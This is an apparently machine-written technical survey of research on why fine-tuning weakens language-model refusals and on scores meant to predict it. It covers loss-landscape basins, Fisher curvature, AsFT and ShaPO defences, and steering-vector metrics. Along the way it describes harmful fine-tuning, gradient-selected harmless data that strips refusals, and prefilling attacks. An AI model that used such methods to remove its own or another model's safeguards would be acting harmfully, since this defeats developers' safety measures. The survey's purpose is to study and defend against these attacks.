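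### VISAGE, a score for the basin

Peng and colleagues turned the picture into a predictor called VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). For a one-dimensional slice,

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)] over α between −0.5 and 0.5, counting only points where S(α) < S_max.

S_max is the worst possible score, which is 100 when S is a compliance rate in per cent. S_max − S(α) is the safety margin at α. The result is an average over three random directions, since adding more barely changed it.

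The condition at the end of the formula matters a great deal. Here are the harmful compliance rates of two invented models, in per cent, measured at steps of 0.1 and identical on both sides of zero:

| Distance from the original (size of α) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

Model A has five points below 100, with margins of 80, 100, 100, 100 and 80, so its score is 460 / 5 = 92. Model B has nine points below 100, with margins that add up to 720, so its score is 720 / 9 = 80. Model B is at least as safe as A at every distance and has a much wider basin, but it scores lower because the average includes its half-broken points and leaves out A's fully broken ones. If all eleven points counted, A would score 42 and B 65.

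VISAGE therefore measures a basin's depth more than its width. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and leave width to future work. A small change in refusals can also change the score sharply. If model A refused one of 80 requests at each of its six broken points, all six would enter the average, each with a margin of 1.25, and its score would fall from 92 to 42.5.

The score depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 scored 74.11 with its default prompt and 20.78 with none. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 90.40 with the prompt written for Llama 2 and 81.10 with none.

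### Does the score predict what fine-tuning will do?

Peng and colleagues propose that a model with a higher VISAGE score will be safer after fine-tuning, whatever the training data. If so, a developer could use the score before releasing a model to predict how safe it would be after fine-tuning, without knowing how anyone would later train it.

Their test of this used two models. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 85.32 and Vicuna 7B v1.5 scored 73.26. After fine-tuning on the same ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 90.0 per cent of the 80 test requests and Vicuna with 95.0 per cent. (Vicuna's score here comes from the table that reports the fine-tuning results. Another table in the paper gives it 77.37 with its default prompt, which leaves the order unchanged.)

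The score puts the two models in the right order, but a random score would do so half the time. The gap between 90.0 and 95.0 per cent is four requests out of 80, well within sampling error. On the full set of 520 requests the rates were 85.2 and 89.2 per cent, which is somewhat better evidence of a difference. When the training set grew to 100 harmful examples, both models complied with all 80 requests.

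An ordinary safety test would have given the same forecast with less computation. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna complied with 2.5 per cent of the 520 requests and Llama with 0.19 per cent. The forecast also had little practical value in this case, because both models lost most of their refusals. The training data, however, made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, compliance was below 2 per cent in both models. VISAGE could not have predicted this because it is calculated only from the model before training.

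Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using newer models and 100 random directions instead of three. They fine-tuned both models on harmless data, using 3,000 randomly chosen instructions in one experiment and four tasks in succession in another. The last column below shows average harmful compliance over the four stages.

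| Model | VISAGE before fine-tuning | Harmful compliance after 3,000 instructions | Average harmful compliance over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 78.5 | 12.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.7 | 9.8% | 44.2% |

The first experiment contradicts the forecast, since the model with the higher score ended up less safe. The second agrees with it, but the standard deviations (13.6 and 22.5 points) are far larger than the gap between the averages. Both comparisons are also uncertain because Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model, so 78.5 and 67.7 may not be on the same scale.

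Their main result again suggests that the data matters. An example's gradient norm measures how strongly it pushes on the weights during training. When the 3,000 instructions were chosen for their middling gradient norms, harmful compliance ended at 5.8 per cent for Qwen and 4.9 per cent for Llama, about half the rates with a random selection. Each model started from the same weights and the same VISAGE score in both cases.

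When Bach and colleagues recalculated VISAGE after fine-tuning, it did track compliance, and the safer versions of each model scored higher. These scores measured models that had already been fine-tuned, so they didn't predict the effect of fine-tuning.

### What a random slice misses

Any forecast based on random directions is open to doubt because training does not move a model's weights at random. In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues studied, between 40 and 90 per cent of the variation in a training path lay in just two dimensions.

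Suppose that fine-tuning only ever moves a model within some fixed subspace, and let d now stand for the number of dimensions in that subspace, out of n in total. Take a random direction of length 1. The squares of its n components add up to 1, and no component is special, so each square is 1/n on average. A random direction looks the same however the axes are turned, so we can turn them until d of them span the subspace. The squared length that falls inside it is then the sum of d squares, which averages

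d / n.

For n = 7 billion and d = 1,000, this is 1,000 / 7,000,000,000, or one part in 7 million. The length itself is the square root of that, about 0.00038. A random step of length 1 therefore moves the model by only 0.00038 within the subspace, while a fine-tuning step of length 1 spends its whole length there. To move equally far in the directions that training uses, a random step would have to be about 2,650 times as long. (Rescaling each layer changes these figures somewhat, but not the conclusion.)

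A random slice can therefore be flat even if safety drops steeply in the directions that matter. Drawing more slices hardly helps, since a hundred random directions still miss nearly all of the subspace. This may also be why three directions were enough to give a stable VISAGE score: they all miss the same things. Li and colleagues make a related point about curvature. A random slice shows roughly the average curvature over all dimensions, so a few steep ones disappear among billions of flat ones. (Finding those few is the purpose of tools such as the Fisher information matrix, which the next section explains.)

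Because random directions miss the path that training takes, Peng and colleagues plotted harmful fine-tuning along the line from the original weights to the final ones. Each pass through the training data moved Llama 2 further along this line until it left the basin. The plot is informative, but researchers can draw it only after fine-tuning ends.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, chose directions using gradients computed on harmful and harmless text. These directions are available before any fine-tuning and should point towards changes that matter. The plots show loss, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, rather than refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless instructions, the shape of the loss surface changed by 1.46 per cent for harmful text and 20.37 per cent for general text. They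 infer that the model's safety mechanisms survive fine-tuning largely intact. But they also say that fine-tuning weakens refusals, so a surface like this can stay almost the same while behaviour gets worse, which makes it a poor guide to how safe the model will be.

### Typical and worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues compare the effects of moving a model's weights in a typical direction and in the worst one. They draw the typical direction at random and search for the worst, which is the direction of the same length that damages the model most. The plots along random directions have broad flat floors for their three models, but in the worst-case plots every ability, including safety, has collapsed by the smallest step shown.

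Real fine-tuning falls between these extremes, and where it falls depends on the data. The direction from Qwen2.5 7B to a version its developers had fine-tuned further looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions unlike the model's earlier training data, produced a direction with a narrower basin. Along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, safety fell quickly while general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up, so testing only those abilities would not have revealed the loss of safety.

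Can anyone say how common the safe directions are, when nobody can test them all? Statistics gives a good answer, and it does not depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose that a researcher tries 44 random directions and safety survives in every one. If the true share of safe directions were 90 per cent or less, the chance of this would be at most 0.9⁴⁴, which is just under 1 per cent. The researcher can therefore say with 99 per cent confidence that the share is above 90 per cent. With a more general version of this argument and far more samples, Chen and colleagues conclude that more than 90 per cent of directions leave Qwen2.5 7B's safety score completely unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. At a level of 0.02 the figure falls to 65 per cent. (The noise level is the typical size of the random number added to each weight. Elsewhere the paper puts the basin's size at 0.003, so the percentages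 are clearer than the distance they apply to.)

This bound applies to randomly drawn directions, so a direction that training or an attacker selects could easily be among the remaining 10 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers every direction. It applies to a smoothed score, meaning the model's average score when random noise of level σ is added to its weights. If the score runs from 0 to 1, the smoothed score cannot change by more than

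1 / (σ√(2π))

per unit of distance, whatever the direction. The reason is that moving the model a little barely changes the cloud of noisy models around it, so the average over the cloud cannot change abruptly. With σ = 0.003 the limit is 133 per unit, which would still allow a perfect score to fall to zero within a distance of 0.0075. The guarantee is sound, but it covers a tiny region, as the distances for Qwen2.5 7B show:

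| Change to the weights | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise at level 0.003, the paper's basin size | 251 |
| Further fine-tuning by the model's developers | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (higher of two learning rates) | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 |
| Region the guarantee covers | 0.01 |

Even the shortest fine-tuning run moved the weights seven times further than the guarantee covers, but only about 1/3,500 of the basin's radius. The distance alone does not show that this run damaged the model's refusals. However, safety falls quickly along harmful directions, so being well inside a basin measured with random noise is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is still safe.

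The d/n calculation suggests why. A random step of length 251 has a component of length only about 251 × 0.00038 = 0.095 in a fixed subspace of 1,000 dimensions. If refusals depended mainly on 1,000 directions (a number chosen for illustration), random noise at the edge of the basin would disturb them about as much as a harmful run of length 0.071.

Chen and colleagues still expect a model's tolerance to random noise to predict how much ordinary fine-tuning will damage it. They tested small language models with 127 million parameters, trained in six different ways. They measured loss on text similar to the models' original training data, so they did not test safety. The model trained with random noise added to its weights did best both under noise and after fine-tuning.

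The results for the other models were less orderly than the paper suggests. At the largest distance tested, a model trained with a mild form of dropout (another way of adding noise during training) tolerated noise better than the conventionally trained one, with a loss of 4.97 against 7.41. After fine-tuning on web text, it did worse, at 10.42 against 8.53. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the two losses works out at 0.6. This is some evidence that noise tolerance helps predict the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, but the sample is very small and the behaviour tested is very different from refusal.

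### Anchoring fine-tuning in a narrow basin

If direction matters so much, a developer could try to keep fine-tuning on a safe one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use a direction that is available for many open models: the chat model's weights minus those of the base model it was made from. They call this the alignment direction. They compared how far three models could move along it, and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before losing their safety:

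| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

In this view the basin is a narrow corridor, long in one direction and tight in another. Their method, AsFT, tries to keep fine-tuning inside it. It splits each change to the weights, ΔW, into a part along the alignment direction and a remainder perpendicular to it, ΔW⊥, and penalises the remainder:

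total loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²

The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. If the alignment direction were (1, 0, 0) and the change were (3, 4, 0), the remainder would be (0, 4, 0) and the penalty would be 16λ.

The researchers tested AsFT by fine-tuning four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 43.1 per cent of unseen malicious requests, compared with 7.6 per cent after AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was almost the same, at 88.3 and 87.8 per cent. Harmful answers remained common when the researchers instead penalised the part of the weight update along the alignment direction.

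Yang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result, because being perpendicular to the alignment direction cannot be enough to make a change dangerous. They argue that perpendicular changes are the dangerous ones, partly because harmful fine-tuning is almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). But in a space with this many dimensions, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one. Their random directions had a cosine of only 0.0085, and Peng and colleagues found random directions to be safe over a considerable distance.

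AsFT may instead work largely by limiting how far the weights move. If almost all of any change is perpendicular to the alignment direction, penalising the perpendicular part is close to penalising the whole change. That would also explain why penalising the part along the alignment direction achieved so little. One result against this explanation is that Lisa, a rival method that also limits how far the weights move, left 19.7 per cent of answers harmful in the same test. But Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways, so comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on distance would be a better test.

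## Curvature and the weight directions safety depends on

Random slices through weight space miss the few directions in which safety falls steeply, and nobody can test billions of directions one at a time. A researcher can instead use calculus to estimate how sensitive the model's behaviour is in every direction at once, using the unmodified model and a sample of safe answers. The estimate holds only for small steps.

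### The Fisher information matrix

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇log π(y|x), is a list with one number per weight, which says how fast the log probability changes as that weight rises. The Fisher information matrix is the average product of these gradients with themselves:

F = average of ∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ

The average is over a set of prompts and the answers the model itself would give. For any unit vector v, vᵀFv is the curvature in that direction, which measures how quickly the model's answers change when the weights move that way.

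To connect this with safety, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define safety as the average log probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the starting model is already perfect by this measure. Any change to it can then only make things worse, so the model sits at the bottom of a bowl, where the slope is zero and curvature is the first thing that matters. For a small weight change Δθ,

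lost safety ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A step of 0.1 along the first raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step along the second raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005, which is 10,000 times less. An increase of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the probability of a safe answer falls to e^−0.5, or 61 per cent, of its previous value. This differs from the change in the harmful compliance rate, because a refusal whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 is still the most likely answer.

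In a real model, the steep directions rarely line up with single weights. But every Fisher matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which the loss splits into separate contributions, as it does here. The curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue. The sensitive subspace consists of every step built from the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

For 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers work on one block of weights at a time, often compress the gradients first, and estimate the matrix from about 100 examples. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, whatever the model, so finding that safety has only a few steep directions is partly a result of the method. How quickly the eigenvalues fall within that hundred is more informative.

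### How few weights refusal needs

The idea that safety occupies a small part of the network comes largely from a pruning experiment. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat for their importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks. They then removed weights that mattered for refusals but not for the tasks. The 7B model had refused harmful requests, but it complied with nearly all of them after about 3 per cent of its weights were removed. Its average accuracy on seven ability tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5.

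Three per cent of 7 billion weights is still 210 million. By the d/n rule, a random step would put 3 per cent of its squared length, or 17 per cent of its length, into a group that large, so random steps would not miss it. Setting a weight to zero is also a large change, whereas the Fisher matrix describes the effects of small ones. The experiment shows that refusal depends on a minority of weights, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on only a few directions.

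Ordinary tasks also depend on some of these weights. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important to refusals without sparing the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 0.35. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found a similar overlap for directions instead of individual weights. The subspaces with the strongest effect on behaviour amplified useful and harmful behaviour together. Moving the weights in a single direction can change refusal and mathematical performance equally sharply.

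Knowing which weights matter for safety did not help much to preserve it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 harmless instructions, which raised harmful compliance to 94 per cent. When they froze the two thirds of the weights most important to safety, harmful compliance still reached 89 per cent, evidently because fine-tuning changed the remaining weights instead.

### How a harmless update can bend

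If safety has only a few steep directions, training on an unrelated task should barely touch them, yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues propose that training starts out in a safe direction and then bends. They call the circumstances in which this happens the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let P pick out the part of any vector that lies in the sensitive subspace. The condition has three parts:

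1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the d steepest directions has a curvature of at least λ, and all the other curvatures add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first update almost misses the sensitive subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace at some minimum rate: ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ. Here ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and (∇g)g says how the gradient changes as the model follows it.

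Two weights are enough to see the bend. Let weight a have no effect on safety and weight b have a safety curvature of 100, and let both start at zero. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is

L = −a − 0.2ab.

At the start, only changing a lowers the loss, so the first update doesn't change b. Once a is above zero, raising b also lowers the loss, and training starts to raise b at a rate of 0.2a. After time t, a is about t and b is about 0.1t², so the lost safety is about ½ × 100 × (0.1t²)² = 0.5t⁴.

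| Training time | a | b | Lost safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00625 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each doubling of the time multiplies the loss of safety by 16. In general, the curvature-weighted distance moved into the sensitive subspace grows at least as fast as about γt²/2. Putting that into the formula for lost safety gives a lower bound of about γ²t⁴/8. If an update overlaps with the subspace from the beginning, the damage grows with t² instead, so doubling the time multiplies it by 4.

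If the fourth-power rule holds, early checks will be falsely reassuring, because a quarter of the way through the period the rule covers, the model would have lost only 1/256 of the safety it loses by the end. A defence that removes the dangerous part of the first update, and never recalculates which part is dangerous, would eventually fail.

### Where the proof is weak

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The starting model must match the ideal distribution of safe answers exactly, although an appendix relaxes this to require only that the quadratic formula is a lower bound on the loss near the starting model. Training must follow the gradient smoothly instead of in finite, noisy steps. The result also holds only early in training, up to a time that the theorem does not specify, so it does not predict how safe a model will be at the end of a long run.

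The argument also has a gap. The proof has an error term that grows with t³, while the predicted loss grows with t⁴. The theorem covers only early training, when t is small and t³ is larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.1 they are 0.001 and 0.0001), so the error could cancel the whole predicted loss.

Suppose the two-weight model has the same fine-tuning loss, but its true safety loss is 50(b − 0.1a²)² instead of 50b². The Fisher matrix at the start and the path of training are unchanged, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But the safe models now lie along a curve that the path closely follows, so at t = 1 the safety loss is about 0.00005 instead of 0.5. Another appendix allows the sensitive subspace to rotate during training, and adds the requirement that the coupling be stronger than the rotation. Some requirement like that seems necessary. Springer and colleagues describe a plausible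 way for safety to be lost, but they don't show that the loss is "structurally inevitable" under their condition, as they claim.

They did not measure the coupling γ in any model or track safety over training time, so the fourth-power rule itself is untested.

### The overlap score

What Springer and colleagues did test is a related quantity, the overlap score. For each block of weights, they compressed the change made by fine-tuning into a list of 4,096 numbers, Δw, and calculated

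overlap score = ΔwᵀFΔw,

with F estimated from 100 safe answers. Apart from the compression and a factor of one half, this is the formula for lost safety.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on seven datasets, in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

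W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At the rank of 64 used here, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 524,000 numbers, or 3 per cent of the number in W. LoRA is popular because it needs far less memory than full fine-tuning.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored each model's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
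|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

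Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the two sets of bad advice and the openly harmful data than for the three benign datasets. The selected Alpaca set did as much damage as the bad advice, but its score was close to those of the benign datasets. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is because LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which a Fisher matrix computed on the original model does not describe.

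Separating harmful datasets from benign ones is also easier than predicting damage. In Qwen, 100 school mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score to 3.42, much closer to the selected Alpaca set (3.68) than to the dialogue summaries (2.15). A score that groups these problems with benign data would classify them correctly but fail to predict the damage they cause. The size of the weight change may also explain some of the separation, because doubling Δw without changing its direction quadruples the overlap score. Comparing the overlap score with the length of Δw alone would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

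The score's formula includes the weight change, which is known only after training, although Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance using only the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix computed beforehand. Once training is over, the developer also has the fine-tuned model and could simply test it on the 520 requests. The score can therefore predict the result of a safety test, which is useful when tests are expensive or unreliable, but it can't predict the effect of training before training happens. Computing it after a short trial run would come closer, but according to the theory, early updates look safer than later ones.

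A real forecast from the starting model would need (∇g)g, the rate at which the gradient turns. Springer and colleagues say this takes too much computation, but it may take less than they suggest, since it can be approximated from two gradients, one at the start and one a tiny step further along.

Scores for the training data are already available in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 method that ranks harmless examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful examples and differ from those of safe ones. Training on the top 100 raised harmful compliance to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a random 100. The selected Alpaca set in the table came from this kind of gradient matching, on Llama 2 7B Chat. So a score computed before training, on a different model, had picked out the one damaging dataset that the overlap score missed after training.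 *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also gives every example a risk score, based on its finding that harmless fine-tuning drifts cumulatively towards dangerous directions. (Persona vectors, a rival predictor of fine-tuning damage, come up in a later section.)

### Refusals can fail while most of the model stays the same

In their November 2025 paper on restoring safety, Bach and colleagues measured six models' losses on a set of texts, or how improbable each model found each text, before and after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The correlation between the losses before and after was 0.77 to 0.995 for harmful text and −0.06 to 0.55 for ordinary text. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if fine-tuning pushed a model into its most sensitive directions, which should change its responses to harmful text a great deal.

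Yet LoRA fine-tuning did weaken refusals, raising the rate of harmful responses from 0–1.4 per cent to 21–26 per cent in the three models whose answers were checked.

The correlation can be high despite this because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the losses. If three harmful texts have losses of 8, 9 and 10 before training and 4, 5 and 6 after it, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though all three texts are now far more probable under the model. In Llama 3 8B the average shifted by only 0.45, so this does not fully explain the high correlation. The harmful texts also came from a collection of instructions, and if the losses cover only the wording of the requests, they are weak evidence of how the model would answer.

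The ease of restoring safety is better evidence that something survives. Bach and colleagues repaired their models by making harmful text less probable, taking larger steps in directions where curvature on ordinary text was low and smaller steps where it was high. Harmful responses fell from 25.5 to 3.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 24.7 to 1.5 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. The repair was incomplete, since the repaired Llama gave harmful responses 63.0 per cent of the time when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, compared with 47.4 per cent for the original.

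Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the curvature and the recovery in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and versions of each that they had trained further on 256 or 10,000 refusals. The extra training reduced harmful compliance to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions then raised it to between 60 and 86 per cent in every version of both models.

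Choosing less risky data helped only a little. When trained on the 100 instructions whose gradients looked least harmful, the Llama versions complied with 53 to 55 per cent of harmful requests. Under a second ranking method the figures were 62 to 71 per cent, and one version complied more often than it had after training on random data.

Their Fisher measurements, made on 100 refusals and 100 science questions, produced three main findings:

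- **Concentration.** Before the extra safety training, the steepest direction in each block held on average 49.1 per cent of the measured curvature for refusals, and 27.1 per cent for science questions.
- **Flattening.** The extra safety training cut the largest safety curvatures about 100-fold in most layers.
- **Sharpening.** After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, safety curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer's MLP. For science questions the rise there was 1.2-fold.

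Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, but that the fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal. When they read the activations layer by layer, the refusal signal still grew towards the end of the network, but the compliance signal grew more. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning run, and 50 were enough after a run on 5,000 examples.

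It is less clear that curvature causes the failure. The gradient for a fixed refusal shrinks as the model becomes more confident in it. In the simplest case, if the model gives the refusal with probability p, the estimated curvature is (1 − p)², so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the curvature 100-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Safety training could therefore produce the flattening just by teaching the model those refusals, especially as the 100 test refusals came from the safety training set. The later sharpening could likewise result from lost confidence, though this would not explain why it appeared only in the last layers.

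Another of their experiments provides weaker evidence than it appears to. They copied the safe model's final-layer activation into the damaged model at the first token of the answer, which restored 96.9 per cent of the safe model's preference for refusing. But a model computes its next-token scores directly from that activation, so copying it would remove almost any difference between two models.

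Training on the same 100 examples also reduced general knowledge, so the contrast between safety and ability is only partial. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 74.3 to 69.7 per cent.

### Keeping the curvature low

If sharp curvature makes refusals fragile, flattening it should protect them. Guo and colleagues tried this during fine-tuning with ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware training. At each step, it finds a nearby setting of the weights where the training loss is worse, then updates the model to lower the loss there, which favours flat regions. They also tried LoRA. The table gives harmful compliance for the two standard chat models, which started at 6 to 7 per cent:

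| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

ASAM helped with 100 examples, particularly in Qwen, and hardly at all with 5,000. LoRA did much better, but its protection of Llama also wore off. Guo and colleagues attribute both effects to lower curvature in the last layers. But LoRA may have helped simply by changing the model less, which would also explain why Llama's general knowledge score stayed at 68.2 per cent after 100 examples.

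A developer can also flatten the safety loss itself before anyone else fine-tunes the model. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ShaPO, which builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. ShaPO first trains a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe answers by their activations, then selects the 1 per cent of neurons whose output directions best match the classifier's. During training, it periodically shifts the selected weights in the direction that most increases the safety loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights.

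On Llama 3 8B, the largest curvature fell along with harmful answers. The last column shows one judge's verdict on HH-RLHF, a benchmark not used in training, and Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed for unreliable preference data:

| Training | Largest curvature | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 65.1% |
| DPO | 15.0 | 23.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 4.6% |
| ShaPO | 6.2 | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from plain DPO, without any deliberate flattening. When Yang and colleagues added selective flattening, the average rate of harmful answers on four unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 28.8 to 26.3 per cent by one judge and from 16.9 to 14.1 per cent by another. Flattening all the weights gave 26.8 and 15.1 per cent, and flattening a random selection did almost nothing. So the choice of weights matters, but the effect is modest. Flattening also increased the 8B model's training time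 from 46 to 89 minutes.

The quadratic formula gives a rough estimate of how much protection to expect. For a fixed tolerable loss, the distance a model can safely move in its worst direction is proportional to 1/√curvature, so reducing curvature from 9.5 to 6.2 extends that distance by about 23 per cent. This estimate assumes that both models start with the same loss, and it may not hold under real fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested new kinds of request and mislabelled training data, but did not fine-tune the finished models to see whether their refusals lasted.

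### What would reconcile the results

These findings are compatible if refusal depends on a small difference between two scores late in the network. Suppose a model's score for refusing is 5.0 and its score for complying is 4.8. If fine-tuning changes them to 4.9 and 5.0, the model complies, although almost everything it computes is unchanged. A small weight change in a sensitive direction could then undo refusals while leaving most losses on harmful text the same, and a few safety examples could restore them.

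That account does not specify whether training moves the weights in the sensitive directions from the start or only as its path curves. To find out, researchers could fine-tune one model on several datasets, save it every few steps, and measure the probability of refusals, the harmful compliance rate, and how far the weights have moved into the sensitive subspace at each save. On a log-log plot against training steps, early damage should rise with a slope of 2 if the weights move in the sensitive directions from the start, and a slope of 4 if the path curves into them.

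Researchers would need to recompute the Fisher matrix at every checkpoint, because the subspace that safety depends on could turn as the weights move, leaving safety unharmed. This would also show whether the last layers sharpen before refusals fail, as they should if sharpening is the cause, or only afterwards. It might also settle a disagreement about where in the network the effect lies. Springer and colleagues found the most overlap in the attention weights that decide which earlier tokens a model draws on, whereas Guo and colleagues found the sharpening in the late MLP layers. They used different models, safety texts and measures, and it is not yet clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

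## Predicting a steering vector's effect from its training examples

Predicting the effect of a weight change takes gradients or many altered copies of the model. Predicting the effect of a difference-of-means vector can start with less computation, because making the vector already involves recording the model's activations on pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. If the activations differ in much the same way across all the pairs, the vector probably captures something the model represents. If they don't, it may be an average of unrelated differences. Two quantities measure this consistency before any steering.

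### Directional agreement

For each pair, subtract the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it, and call the result Δᵢ. The steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each difference and v:

directional agreement = average of (Δᵢ · v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with it. All four differences are equally long, but (1, 3) and (1, −3) mostly cancel, so the vector they produce is a third as long as the one from (3, 1) and (3, −1).

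Using few pairs inflates the agreement, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. If n differences have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, their agreement is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten pairs and 0.06 for 250. An agreement of 0.3 from ten pairs is therefore little evidence that the differences share a direction, while the same agreement from 250 pairs is much stronger evidence.

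### The discriminability index

The other quantity, d', ignores the pairing and asks how far apart the two groups lie along the vector. Projecting every activation onto the vector gives one number per example, and

d' = |mean with − mean without| / √(½(variance with + variance without)).

Suppose the examples with the behaviour fall at 3 and 5, and those without it at −1 and 1. The means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, so d' = 4/√1 = 4. If the examples with the behaviour fall at 0 and 8 instead, and those without it at −4 and 4, the means are still 4 and 0, but the groups now overlap. Both variances are 16, so d' = 4/√16 = 1. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the means sorts 69 per cent of examples correctly when d' is 1, 84 per cent when it is 2 and 98 per cent when it is 4.

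A dataset can have high agreement and a low d', or the reverse. Suppose the examples with the behaviour fall at 10, 20 and 30 along the vector, and their partners without it fall at 9, 19 and 29. Every difference is +1, so agreement is perfect, but d' is only 0.12 because activations vary far more between questions than between the two answers to each question. Now suppose the activations with the behaviour are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and both partners are at (0, 0). Agreement is only 0.32, but the two groups don't overlap along the vector.

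### Thirty-six behaviours in Llama 2

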